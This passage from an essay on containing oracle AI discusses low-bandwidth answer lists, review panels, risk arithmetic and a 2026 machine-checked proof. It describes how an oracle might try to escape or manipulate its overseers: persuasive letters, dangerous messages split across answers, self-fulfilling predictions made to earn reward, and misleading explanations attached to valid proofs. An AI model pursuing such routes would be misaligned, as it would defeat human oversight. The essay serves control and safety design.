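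But the panel can foresee the consequences of asking for a bulldozer only if the oracle designs an ordinary one. If the design ran on a new and extremely concentrated source of energy, even testing the prototype might be dangerous, and an army might want the energy source for other purposes. The panel could prevent this by asking for a design that uses only parts already on sale. The bulldozer would probably be less impressive, but any competent engineer could check the parts list.

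### The low-bandwidth oracle

The panel can know much more about the answer if people write all the possible answers themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which may only choose from a short list fixed in advance. At its most extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no". A longer list might contain 32 existing drugs, and the question would be which to test first against a particular cancer.

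Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that wants to escape. Even if it could compose a letter that would persuade anyone to release it, it couldn't send the letter by choosing drug number 17 from a list. Instead of listing specific answers, operators could estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow any shorter message. This would be more flexible, but nobody would have read the possible messages beforehand, and the estimate might be wrong.

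If the oracle must choose from a list of 32 drugs, the sum over answers in the formula for expected harm has only 32 terms, and the panel can consider each one. The panel should assess each drug as if the oracle had already chosen it. Even an old cough medicine could do harm if a superintelligent oracle picked it, because desperate patients might start taking large doses long before the trial ended.

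The panel also has to examine the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the list defines only part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. In one of their examples, the list *L* consists of companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle's reward for choosing company *o* is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

Here |*L*| is the number of companies and *r(o)* is the rank the operators give the chosen company based on how its shares performed over the next week. Choosing the best performer earns a reward of 1 and choosing the worst earns 0. A clever enough oracle could work out from the list and the reward what people wanted to know, even if nobody wrote the question down.

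People read this oracle's answers, so it could earn the full reward by making a self-fulfilling prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether the oracle answers, such as which river will rise highest next week.

The low-bandwidth oracle can tell people very little. It cannot suggest a thirty-third drug, for example. Its operators will be tempted to make up for this by asking more questions, and the possible combinations of answers multiply quickly. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 combinations, and twenty can form 1,048,576. If the panel spent a minute on each combination and took no breaks, it would need about 17 hours for ten answers and about two years for twenty. If each question also depended on the earlier answers, the panel might have to approve up to 1,023 different questions in advance to cover ten rounds.

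The panel cannot avoid this work by reviewing each answer separately, because answers that are safe alone may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who are confident that any five-bit message is safe. There are only 32 such messages, but the operators' question has 1,024 possible answers, so they could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. The panel could read all 32 possible messages from each oracle without considering most of the 1,024 pairs. If nobody can check the first half until the second half arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

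If people can check the first half on its own, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. So the design suits questions that people can break into small parts and verify one at a time. Each oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, or a single oracle could spread a dangerous message over many answers.

These precautions mainly guard against an oracle that wants to escape. They protect less against information hazards, since even an honest "yes" can be one.

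### What a correct proof leaves unknown

Long answers are not always hard to check. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, warn that hard-to-verify answers could let an AI system carry out intricate plans without its user noticing. They recommend work on oracles limited to mathematics and on connecting these oracles to proof-checking software.

A proof has since shown how well such checking can work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. It is far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines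 to check new results*.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. One of these programs checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

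A panel could have arranged most of this before anyone asked for a proof. Its members could have agreed on the formal statement and chosen the checking programs without knowing anything about how the proof would work. The statement is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts have vetted it carefully.

However, none of these checks shows what the proof makes possible. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari concluded that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

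Petar Boyvalenkov, a mathematician who directs the Institute of Mathematics and Informatics at the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, expected the proof to have no direct practical effects. He explained in an interview in Darik News' *Може ли AI да разбие криптирането* ("Can AI break encryption") that people had long worked as if the hypothesis were true. The proof also doesn't threaten RSA, a widely used encryption method. Breaking RSA requires finding the two primes whose product is a particular huge number, while the hypothesis is about how many primes there are on average. Boyvalenkov thought the real new value lay in the proof's ideas, which people have yet to understand.

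So the panel could have foreseen the consequences of the verdict much better than those of the proof. "True" was one of two possible verdicts, and mathematicians had already derived hundreds of results that depended on it. But nobody had a list of methods the proof might contain, and an earlier proof might have misled the panel about them. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the full one, and mathematicians who studied that proof found many familiar ideas. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating thought the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different at first glance, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

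People reacted to the proof before anyone understood it. Zakura, a team that builds infrastructure for the cryptocurrency Zcash, urged users to move out of an older part of the system, citing the Riemann result and unsubstantiated rumors about factoring large numbers, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). Zakura itself called the relevant practical attacks "highly speculative", and analysts at the brokerage firm K33 noted that the proof does not provide a way to attack cryptography. A panel could have been certain that the proof was correct without expecting it to affect anyone's savings.

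Most subjects have nothing like Lean. A clinical trial can show that a drug helps cancer patients live longer, but it takes years and detects only the effects that researchers measure.

### How small risks add up

A panel that is right about nearly every question may still approve a disastrous one eventually. Suppose that one approved question in 1,000 has a disastrous answer that its wording does not reveal, and that the questions are independent of each other. The chance of at least one disastrous answer among *n* questions is then

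$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$$

For 5,000 questions, the chance is 99 percent. If the panel halves the rate to one in 2,000, the chance is still 92 percent. To lower it to 10 percent, the panel would have to reduce the rate to about one in 47,000, or keep the original rate and approve only about 100 questions.

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. How much halving the rate helps also depends on whether people can recover from a disaster. If they can, it helps a great deal, because the expected number of disasters among the 5,000 questions falls from 5 to 2.5. But if the first disaster would kill everyone, it helps much less, because the chance of at least one disaster falls only from 99 to 92 percent.

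The questions may not be independent, since they all go to the same oracle. Suppose the panel thinks its oracle either never gives disastrous answers or gives one for every 500 questions, and considers both equally likely. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one disaster in 5,000 questions is now about 50 percent, because only the second kind of oracle would cause one, and it almost certainly would.

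The panel could learn from a record of harmless answers how rare disasters are, but only slowly. If one answer in 1,000 led to disaster, there would be a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 questions without a disaster. So 3,000 harmless answers would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower, provided that the questions were as ambitious as those still to come. But if the rate is not lower, a panel that tries to collect this evidence has at least a 95 percent chance of a disaster before it finishes.

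### Reviewing the answer separately

The panel could lower the rate by separating approval to ask a question from approval to release the answer or act on it. The first approval would let the operators put the question to the oracle and show the reply to a few named people. A second review would decide whether to destroy the answer, keep it secret, release part of it, or let somebody act on it. The US research policy of 2026 has a similar second stage, which requires researchers to halt an approved experiment if it turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's study of safe completions also supports judging answers over requests.

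Anthropic and OpenAI handled the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026 in much this way. Deciding to test their models' cryptographic abilities did not commit the companies to publishing what the models found, and the joint statement Anthropic published does not name the affected algorithms. The companies tightened security around their most capable models after the discoveries, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*.

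A second review must catch nearly all disastrous answers to make a long series of questions safe. Suppose again that one approved question in 1,000 has a disastrous answer, and that the second reviewers recognize 80 percent of such answers. They would release an average of one disastrous answer per 5,000 approved questions, and the chance of releasing at least one over that many questions would be 63 percent. If they recognized 99 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent.

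The second reviewers also learn the answer. If it forecasts that a bank will fail, they could sell their shares in the bank. If it explains how to break an encryption method, they become targets for spies. If nine reviewers each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaking an answer, the chance that it leaks is about 9 percent. With two reviewers, the chance falls to about 2 percent, but fewer people are looking for the danger. The reviewers would also be the first people influenced by a manipulative answer.

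Reviewers may also fail to understand what they are reading. Two researchers needed nearly a month just to become confident that Claude's attack on weakened AES worked. A review group that received the Riemann proof on 20 November could have confirmed by the next day that it was correct, but would still have had no human-readable text from which to judge what the methods might lead to.

One contributor to the 2012 thread recommended asking for proofs both in English and in machine-checkable form. Reviewers could read the English version, but the machine would check only the formal one. An oracle could attach a misleading English explanation to a valid proof, and reviewers who could not follow the proof might not notice.

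The reviewers could hold an answer back until somebody understands it. If the answer is a cure for cancer, this could take years, and patients who might have lived would die in the meantime. The reviewers could instead approve a small, reversible part of the plan. A manufacturer could run one new bulldozer in a quarry for a year, and doctors could give a new treatment to 20 volunteers who have no other options. Such a trial would reveal harms that appear quickly in the people or places involved, but if all 20 volunteers were over 70, it would not reveal that the treatment makes people sterile.
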